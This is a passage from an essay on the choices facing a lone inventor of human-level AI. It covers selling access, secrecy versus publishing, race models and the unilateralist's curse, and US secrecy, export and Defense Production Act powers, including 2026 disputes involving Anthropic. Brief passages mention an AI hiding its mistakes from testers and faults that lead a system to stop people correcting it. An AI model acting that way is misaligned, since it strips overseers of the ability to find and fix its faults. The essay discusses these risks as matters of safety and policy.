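Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation helped the accused Chinese laboratories. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful", but that the company could not quantify them precisely. Fox News had not yet received replies from the three laboratories Anthropic accused. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

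The accusers also have their own interests. Semafor points out that Anthropic has long supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that many people accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

Given these volumes, the inventor might do better to sell a few expensive answers than many cheap ones. Selling 10,000 answers a month at $1,000 each would earn $10 million a month, and it would take more than a century to give out 16 million. But it would take only 15 months to reach DeepSeek's 150,000, and a human-level AI's answer might be a whole program or design, from which a rival could learn far more than from a chat. With so few customers, the inventor could check who each of them was, though they would also be in a good position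 to identify the inventor.

### The inventor's share, and fame

Even successful innovators keep only a small part of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations after the Second World War. Their share started at about 7% and shrank as their advantage wore off. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

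At that rate, an AI that created $1 trillion of value would earn its inventor $22 billion. The estimate is an average for businesses across the economy, many of which had lawyers and sales departments. A lone inventor might capture a far smaller share, but even 0.01% of $1 trillion would be $100 million.

Nordhaus's estimate also makes publishing look like less of a sacrifice, because the inventor gives up only the small share of the benefits they could have kept. Everyone else's share may arrive sooner, along with whatever harm the system does. The inventor may recover some of the lost income through job offers, prizes and investors. *The returns from innovation* (2004), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the estimate, presents fame as a partial remedy for these low returns.

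The nuclear physicists' worries about credit suggest that some inventors may care more about fame than money. A commitment lets a silent inventor prove priority later, but the inventor may not live to receive the credit. James Ellis of GCHQ died in November 1997, a few weeks before the agency acknowledged his work on public-key cryptography.

The desire for credit can also break up a team. If one of three partners wants fame and the other two want money, the first has a reason to reveal the secret. It would help to agree early on how to share the credit, and to put all their names in the file they commit to.

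Members of a small team inside a company have less to sell, since their employer probably owns the system. They may gain through shares or promotion if the company does well. Publishing is the option most likely to make them famous, but it could also get them fired or sued.

### The courses compared

| Course | Income | Exposure | Can the inventor reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the system off and staying silent | None | Low, unless a partner talks | Yes, but a rival may get there first |
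| Covert use | Monthly profit until the secret ends, limited by chips and by the need to avoid attention | Banks, customers and chip suppliers may get suspicious | Mostly. The inventor can stop, but the sales leave records. |
| Proof without disclosure | None directly, but it brings credit and may raise a later price | Everyone learns that there is something to steal | No one can take back the announcement, but the system can stay secret |
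| Selling access | Potentially high for as long as the lead lasts | Customers can train copies on the answers and may identify the inventor | Partly. The inventor can close accounts but can't recall answers. |
| Selling the weights | Probably one large payment | The buyer can copy, alter or resell the system | No |
| Selling the method | About 40 out of 100 in Anton and Yao's example | The buyer can rebuild the system and has a motive to silence the inventor | No |
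| Handing over to a chosen party | Whatever the recipient agrees to pay, perhaps a salary or a prize | Depends on the recipient's security and intentions | No, unless the recipient cooperates |
| Publishing | Little from sales, but fame, job offers and perhaps investors | Everyone has what was published, so thieves have less reason to pursue the inventor | No |

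## Which choice is safest for everyone else, and whom should the inventor tell?

The most profitable choice for the inventor may be dangerous for other people. Publishing the method could let anyone with enough chips build human-level AI. But if the inventor keeps it secret, one person or a small team decides for everyone whether the system is safe.

### The case for silence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Information Hazards*, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

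In Bostrom's terms, the weights are a data hazard, like the genome of a deadly pathogen, because the details themselves are dangerous. The method is an idea hazard, because a skilled person may need only the general idea to work out the rest. An announcement that reveals neither can still encourage imitators, as Gidney warned. It may point them to ideas already in print, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

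Partial secrecy can backfire. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder on it. He also describes a knowing-too-much hazard, in which having information makes someone a target. Anyone the inventor confides in takes on some of this risk, including a friend asked only for advice.

His discussion of military research suggests that keeping quiet may not be enough. Secrets may leak faster when one side is far ahead, and it may be impossible to hide more than about one generation of weapons. The leader's inventions would then mostly speed up both sides, so a country with far better conventional weapons than its enemies might be wiser not to rush to build an atomic bomb. Similarly, an inventor who tells nobody but has the AI design ever more powerful successors makes a leak more harmful. Silence is probably safer if the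 inventor also leaves the system as it is or switches it off.

Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. The catalogue gives the inventor reasons to hesitate but doesn't show that silence is best.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a more specific argument, using a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

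The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

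s = Δ / e.

The leader can't be more careful than this without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6. A lead at least as large as the enmity allows complete safety.

Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. A strong team expects to be ahead and can afford to take care, so only weak teams take large risks. When teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

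| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, though an inventor with a working system can hardly return to it. Public knowledge is usually at least as dangerous as private knowledge, but the last row shows that public knowledge is safer when cutting corners matters a lot and the teams are not very hostile.

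The model makes simplifying assumptions that matter here: the best score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race ends with the first AI. If an inventor already has one, the model applies best to a later race to build something more powerful. In the model, learning about a rival's capability doesn't improve one's own. Publishing the method would improve rivals' capability, which would shrink both Δ and the leader's safety towards zero. So the model is a better argument against publishing the method than against revealing that the system exists.

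Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), made the race depend partly on luck. With two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. Whoever leads by half a point wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

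When states learn where they stand in the race, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge. They mention Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

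They expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving a known technology. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs an idea nobody has found, most rivals will still be searching when they hear of the inventor's success, so the announcement may not be very dangerous. Small leads matter much more once rivals have the method.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard also holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The inventor should therefore worry more about giving rivals a way to catch up than about letting them learn how far behind they are.

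### The case for telling

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that companies should not train AGI in secret. He expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether such a system could be trusted, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The group would invite few outside experts because of the security risks.

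He compares this to the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did a lot of calculations and decided it was safe. People deciding whether to trust an AGI would have to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

Some faults in an AI are easy to find and correct, but others may lead it to stop people from noticing or fixing them. If a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of hurried, secret development is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe.

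Kokotajlo also worries about what happens if the system does work as intended. The few people in charge could use it to take over the government, or give in to smaller temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. He used to think it was enough for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks they would also be tempted to abuse that much power.

Both worries are greater with a lone inventor. A few dozen people can at least disagree with each other, but a lone inventor may be the only person who has tested the system, and has strong reasons to want it to pass.

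*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* adds that secrecy can hide an organisation's declining performance, because its early successes eventually become public and earn it a good reputation while its current failures stay hidden. The post concludes that secrecy should be rare and short-term. An inventor could make a similar mistake by remembering the months when the system behaved well and keeping later problems secret.

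### Does the argument apply to an unknown inventor?

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind partly because he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out about a secret American project even if the public didn't. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from most of Congress.

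These points are much weaker for a lone inventor whom no spies know about. Rivals may be racing to build AGI, but they aren't yet pursuing the inventor's method, and an announcement could persuade them to start.

Kokotajlo proposes that the public know what the newest systems can do and be able to criticise the people in charge, but that the weights be kept from terrorists. Once a company's system reached certain test scores, the company would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to publish a safety case, a detailed argument that the system is not endangering people, and let employees criticise that argument in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models the company was using internally. He guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking them.

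A lone inventor could hardly monitor ten thousand people. At the rate assumed earlier, one leak per person every ten years, a group that size would leak about a thousand times a year. They could leak only the system's answers, but rivals could use those for distillation. Ten carefully chosen testers might still find many of the faults the inventor had missed.

More scrutiny also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kokotajlo accepts that under his proposals the same small group would still make the decisions, though after a much wider discussion. He says he isn't confident in the argument and is even less confident in the particular policies.

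### What the inventor can disclose separately

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* discusses many of these disagreements. It treats openness as several separate choices, because a developer can share some kinds of information and withhold others.

He was most worried about openness on science and source code, which together correspond roughly to the method. Suppose an AI needs six months of safety work that nobody can start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can stop for six months and still be ahead. If everybody has the same code, a developer who stops may let a less careful one go first. The same is true if the safe version is much slower than the unsafe one.

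Sharing the method makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But Bostrom points out that sharing can also make a small group more likely to build transformative AI first. If the last step is a single insight added to published ideas, a "guy in a garage" has a better chance than if every developer had to make all the discoveries alone.

Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that many competing AIs would keep each other under control, since several AIs might be no more likely than one to act in humans' interests. If their makers all copied the same method, the AIs might also share a dangerous fault.

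Bostrom thinks being open about research is less risky long before advanced AI arrives, because the information would probably spread before the final stage anyway. The lone inventor has already reached that stage, so publishing the method now is likely to do more harm than publishing an earlier step would have.

Openness about capability gives people time to prepare and may lead them to spend more on safety. It may also make competitors hurry, and it shows governments where to intervene.

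Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less feedback on safety. Outsiders' opinions should therefore help safety work more than capability work.

If the inventor's design is new, a full safety report might reveal the method. But if the system hid its mistakes from testers, the inventor could report that and describe the test that caught it. This could help other developers without explaining how the system learns.

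Openness about goals generally helps too. Rivals who expect to benefit from the inventor's success have less reason to cut corners. In the race model this lowers e, and the table shows that halving e reduces the risk from 42% to 23% when μ is 2 and there is full public knowledge. But people have little reason to believe a stranger's good intentions. Shares in the project or a signed agreement to divide the profits would be more convincing.

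The inventor could therefore publish safety findings widely, tell a smaller audience about the system's capability, and keep the method and weights secret. Kokotajlo proposes a fairly similar compromise, but he wants the whole public to know what the system can do. Bostrom describes the same dispute without settling it. Some people worry that a wide public debate would produce more heated argument than understanding, while others think the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

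### When any one of several people can release it

Even a well-meaning inventor can be wrong about whether release is safe. If several people have the same discovery, only one of them has to make that mistake for the discovery to be released.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), calculate how quickly this risk grows. Suppose releasing the AI would be harmful, but each of N holders has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them releases it is

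P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five holders and a 10% chance of error each, P is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten holders it is 65%. Even if every holder is careful and wants only the common good, the most optimistic one makes the decision. This formula holds only if their mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same test and err only when it misleads them, P stays at 10%.

One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked in the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy and fuelled the Cold War.

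Another example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb and at first told nobody. After war broke out he confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and his co-authors say unilaterally triggered Britain's bomb project. That seems to overstate his role, since French results published in April 1939 had already led a British physicist to warn the government.

With a lone holder, N = 1 and the risk is just p. But p may be much higher than 10% for someone who has nobody to check their reasoning and would become famous by publishing. A single holder with a 41% chance of misjudging the danger is as risky as five holders with a 10% chance each. The inventor also can't be sure of being the only holder, because others may be hiding the same discovery. Each later discoverer will face the same decision, so silence can delay a harmful release but may not prevent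 it.

A team can reduce the risk by agreeing on a voting rule. If any of three partners can publish alone, a harmful release happens 27% of the time at p = 10%. If all three must agree, it happens 0.1% of the time. But if publishing a warning would be right and each partner has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, requiring unanimity would block the warning 27% of the time. With a majority vote, each kind of mistake happens 2.8% of the time, again assuming the partners judge independently.

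Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They should share their evidence and reasoning if they can, and might also defer to a group's judgement even when they disagree with it.

Someone who can't consult the others should imagine being the most optimistic of them and ask whether acting would still be right. In one worked example, the true values and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act if the estimated benefit is above 0, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. So an inventor who suspects that three others have the same discovery needs much stronger evidence before publishing than one who is sure of being alone.

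*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a collective-action flaw affecting every kind of agent, although rational agents can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues' own calculation supports this, but few people know enough about how many rivals they have and what errors those rivals typically make to work out the right allowance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Unpopular individuals have often turned out to be right. Many of their mistakes could be undone, though, which isn't true of publishing a model's weights.

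### Whom to tell first

A few trusted experts are probably the best people to tell first. They can question the system through a controlled login while the inventor keeps the weights and the method. If the inventor would misjudge a harmful release as safe 10% of the time, and three experts with the same error rate then vote by majority, a harmful release would pass both checks 0.28% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The true figure would be higher, because the experts see mainly what the inventor shows them and may make the same mistakes.

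Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows, including the inventor, leaks once every ten years on average, an inventor who tells five experts can expect the first leak after about 20 months. Two or three experts might be enough if one understands AI safety and another understands security. However, they may have no legal power to protect the inventor, and they could become targets too.

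A safety institute has better equipment and experience. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests companies' models before release. But it is part of the British government, so telling it means telling a government. An independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, would suit an inventor who wants a technical opinion first, though it would still need enough security to keep the discovery secret.

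A single government could offer physical protection and expert help, but it could also take control of the system. Kokotajlo expects that the leaders of a secret AGI project would tell the US president early, partly to protect themselves from whistleblowers. A president who already supported the project would probably regard anyone who exposed it as a traitor. An inventor who wants outside scrutiny should therefore arrange it before telling a government, or at least at the same time.

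Telling several governments would make it harder for one of them to monopolise the system. But any of them could leak the secret, and they might start a race once they learned that the others knew. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ at 2, maximum enmity and full public knowledge, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. The risk would be lower if the governments were less hostile to each other. The inventor would have to tell them all at about the same time, since whoever heard first would have a lead.

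A public announcement makes it harder for one company or government to take over quietly. It also alerts thieves and competitors, so it should probably come after the experts have checked the system, and should leave out the method. An inventor who expects a rival to succeed within weeks may not have time for all these steps and might have to warn the public sooner.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

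A leading laboratory has the chips and staff to test the system properly, but it is a direct competitor and could use the method immediately. OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a way around this conflict. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

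In December 2023 a much smaller company, VERSES AI, tried to use this clause. VERSES, whose chief scientist was the neuroscientist Karl Friston, was developing systems based on active inference, a theory of how brains predict and act. The company published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, saying it had found a path to AGI and inviting OpenAI to assist it. No public partnership followed.

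The episode doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to strong evidence, because the letter gave the board only a claim and no system to test. VERSES was also publicly traded and could benefit from the publicity whatever OpenAI did. But better evidence wouldn't fix a weakness in the clause, which left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared the right values, when saying yes would mean OpenAI had to stop competing.

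The charter was also a public promise, not a contract with the inventor, so OpenAI can change or withdraw it. OpenAI has also reorganised its business since 2018. An inventor should check the current wording and ask for a signed agreement before showing OpenAI anything. The agreement would need to name an outside judge and define assistance, for instance as a certain number of chips or a pause in OpenAI's own training.

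### Could software disclosure be a model?

Researchers who privately report a software flaw to the program's maker often set a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline pressures the maker because the team may publish the flaw even if the fix isn't ready.

Human-level AI has no vendor in this sense. The inventor made the system, and nearly everyone is at risk. No patch would prepare a country for cheap machine labour or stop thieves from misusing stolen weights. Publishing the method after 90 days would mostly harm people who had no way to fix the problem.

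The comparison works better for particular discoveries. If the AI finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker is the vendor and can repair it. If the inventor finds a fault that other laboratories' systems probably share, those laboratories are the vendors, and the patch might be a change in training or a better test. The inventor could send both reports privately, without revealing the method or weights.

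Deciding when to end secrecy about the system itself is harder. At the 25% monthly rate assumed earlier for leaks and rediscovery combined, a secret has a 47% chance of lasting three months. A fixed date for disclosure might therefore come too late, or before anybody has finished the safety tests.

The inventor could tie disclosure to both a date and certain events. The experts might review the decision every month, and announce what the system can do if a rival reveals a similar system, thieves take the weights, or the inventor disappears. They would need a sealed file with the test results and safety findings. The file should leave out the method, so that the inventor's arrest or death doesn't automatically release the method.

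## What could a government do to the inventor?

Yampolskiy feared that the state would seize the discovery or silence the inventor. American law gives officials some power to do both, but most of these powers apply only after the inventor does something such as applying for a patent, dealing with foreigners or offering a product for sale. No American law makes an AI secret just because it is powerful.

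### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the office issues a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, as PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* (2026) explains. The government renews most orders.

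At the end of September 2018, 5,792 secrecy orders were in force, the most in over two decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The present number may well be higher. The government issued only 132 new orders in the 2017 fiscal year, about one for every 4,500 of the roughly 600,000 applications the patent office receives annually. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 39 "John Doe" orders that year, which cover private inventions that the government has no stake in. A human-level AI would be much more likely to receive an order. The government doesn't publish its current criteria, but Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* lists encryption and cybersecurity among the sensitive fields, and such a system would probably be good at both.

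An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be jailed for up to two years. The Act also lets the inventor claim compensation for the harm the order caused and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it thinks fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But the inventor would have to prove how much the AI would have earned during the years when it couldn't legally be sold.

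The Act covers only inventions in patent applications, so it does not apply to an inventor who never files. (Filing abroad first does not avoid the Act, because that requires a licence if the invention was made in the United States.) An application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to rebuild it, so filing gives the government the method and the power to stop the inventor from telling anyone else. A patent on an AI method would be hard to enforce anyway, so the inventor loses little by not filing.

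Britain has similar secrecy rules for patents, but applicants have a weaker claim to compensation, since ministers may pay those who suffer hardship but don't have to. Even if an inventor never applies for a patent, ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block a deal that gives a buyer control over an idea or technique, if the deal threatens national security. In July 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

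### Ideas that are born secret

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data on how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel are "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone thinks of them, unless the government has declassified them. The definition makes no exception for someone who works them out at home, which is why lawyers call such ideas "born secret".

The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had worked this out from interviews and unclassified sources. In March, Judge Robert Warren of the federal court in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He reasoned that wrongly stopping it would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He also thought readers could debate nuclear policy without the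 technical details.

Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different, partly because Congress had passed a law specifically about nuclear data.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that revealed much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article in November. So no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. The injunction lasted about six months and failed because it bound one magazine while other people were free to work on the same problem.

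No law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, as US law does for nuclear weapons design. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The work of an inventor who is alone and privately funded meets none of these conditions, though a defence contract could change that. Congress could pass a law for AI like the nuclear one, but it would have trouble defining what the law covers. Bomb design is a narrow subject, but the method for a human-level AI might look like other machine learning research until somebody ran it.

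The nuclear rule might still apply to some of the system's answers. An AI that can do a weapons designer's job could produce Restricted Data for anyone who asks, so the inventor would need to block such answers before giving anyone access.

### The quarrel over cryptography

Cryptography in the late 1970s is a closer match for AI, because university researchers were making discoveries that spy agencies wanted to keep to themselves. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that its members might break arms export law by publishing papers on cryptography. That October, Martin Hellman presented papers in place of his students on the advice of a Stanford lawyer.

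The following spring, the patent office sent secrecy orders to two inventors of encryption devices: George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Carl Nicolai, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler with some friends. Davida's university protested, reporters took up both stories, and the government withdrew both orders within the year. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers also advised the White House that using the arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

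The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with the universities, and in 1981 a study group recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. Authors could refuse any changes the agency requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did send in papers, but the arrangement could not stop others from publishing without review, and open cryptography grew into a large field.

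Publicity seems to have helped Davida and Nicolai more than any right of appeal did. An inventor in hiding would have no university to protest on their behalf and no reporter who knew the story. This is a good reason to tell at least a lawyer before approaching a government.

### Export controls

Export law reaches further than patent law because it covers ordinary conversations. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the method were controlled, an American inventor could commit an offence by explaining it to a Canadian partner at home.

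At present no rule controls AI models as a class. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the largest models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule would not have covered the inventor Byrnes imagines, whose training run would use 1/5,000 of the threshold number of operations. General bans on dealing with embargoed countries and some military users still apply.

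However, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic such a letter, ordering it to keep all foreign nationals away from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

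Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters (2026). The immediate cause was a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought the bypass gave users something like a cyberweapon, while Anthropic said it exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

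The department exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June and withdrew the requirement four days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* notes that the government never published anything about the episode in its official register.

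The order's legal basis was doubtful. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from a few named countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It also treated asking a model a question as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

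The government's best reply may be that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the version that users run. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the department withdrew the requirement a week later. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department claimed similar power over remote use of advanced chips in November, although it had earlier supported the bill, apparently assuming it needed a new law.

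An inventor who sells access could receive the same kind of letter, and wilfully breaking export law carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and that other models were already catching up with Mythos. This objection is much weaker for an inventor with the only human-level AI, because that AI would exist in one place.

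Export control doesn't force the inventor to give the government anything, and it doesn't cover material that is already public. This exception gives an inventor who expects an export control letter a perverse incentive to publish the weights before it arrives.

### Can the government make the inventor hand it over?

The main power to compel a business comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Under Title I, the president can require businesses to fill government orders first, make a capable supplier accept a contract, and direct where materials and services go. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for a year. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

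The government often uses its power under the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that it has hardly used the rest of that power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it extends. By default, a company may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. An inventor who sells access to the system supplies a service, and the government could probably demand to be served first. An inventor who uses the system covertly supplies no such service, and one who sells the system's answers could argue that the weights are a different product. Officials could reply that the Act's language about directing materials and services is very broad, and the Commerce Department can also override the default rule.

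A demand to retrain the system would be harder to defend. In 2016 a New York judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had not given him that authority. Rozenshtein thinks the government's case would be stronger under the Defense Production Act, which grants some power to compel, but he expects courts might still reject it.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the Act to threaten Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to change its mind. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that if Anthropic refused, the government might invoke the DPA and declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. Anthropic refused, and the government applied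 the label but, as far as is publicly known, never issued a DPA order.

The courts disagreed about the label at first. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*), but another court declined to block the label. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Fortune, 2026). She noted that the DPA threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied it was a danger. A week later, a Pentagon official said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

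A rich company with good lawyers therefore needed six months to win, and winning did not immediately remove the penalty. At the rates assumed earlier, an inventor's secret would probably not last six months.

The DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap law signed that month extended it, probably only until December. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 would renew it for five years but allow orders under Title I only in a declared national, natural or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

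If the inventor has a patent, the government can use the invention without asking, and the inventor can only sue for reasonable payment. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government may owe compensation for taking one.

None of these laws clearly allows officials to make someone explain an idea that exists only in their head. But officials could pressure the inventor by investigating something else. An inventor who used thousands of accounts in invented names, as Tegmark's Omegas did, would face many possible charges. Foreigners are especially vulnerable. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, refused to sign it.

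### What protection could a government offer?

An inventor who goes to the government voluntarily would presumably want guards, a secure place to run the system, a promise of immunity and some money. American law partly provides for each, but no public scheme seems to offer all four to an AI inventor.

The federal witness protection programme can move people and give them new identities, but it exists for witnesses to crimes. National laboratories have guarded buildings and large computers, but they use them for their own projects. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government, but it concerns the release of models and does little to help a frightened inventor.

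Immunity is also limited. Prosecutors can agree not to charge someone for particular offences. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. That could help a member of a small group inside a company who thinks the employer is breaking the law, but not one who only thinks the employer is being reckless.

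The easiest thing for the government to provide is money. The Defense Production Act allows it to make loans and commit to purchases, and an agency could also just sign a contract with the inventor. Past payments have not been very generous, though. Fermi and his Italian colleagues patented a way of slowing neutrons that turned out to be essential for reactors, and in 1953, after a long dispute, the American government paid them a total of about $300,000.

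If an inventor accepts government help and the system runs in a government building under a government contract, officials can argue that they control it and classify it. The inventor may then lose the right to talk about it. An inventor should therefore have a lawyer negotiate written terms before revealing their name or location. A sealed test and a dated commitment would let the lawyer show that the system is real. The terms should say who may run the system, who may see the safety results and what the inventor may still say in public.

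### Would rival states attack?

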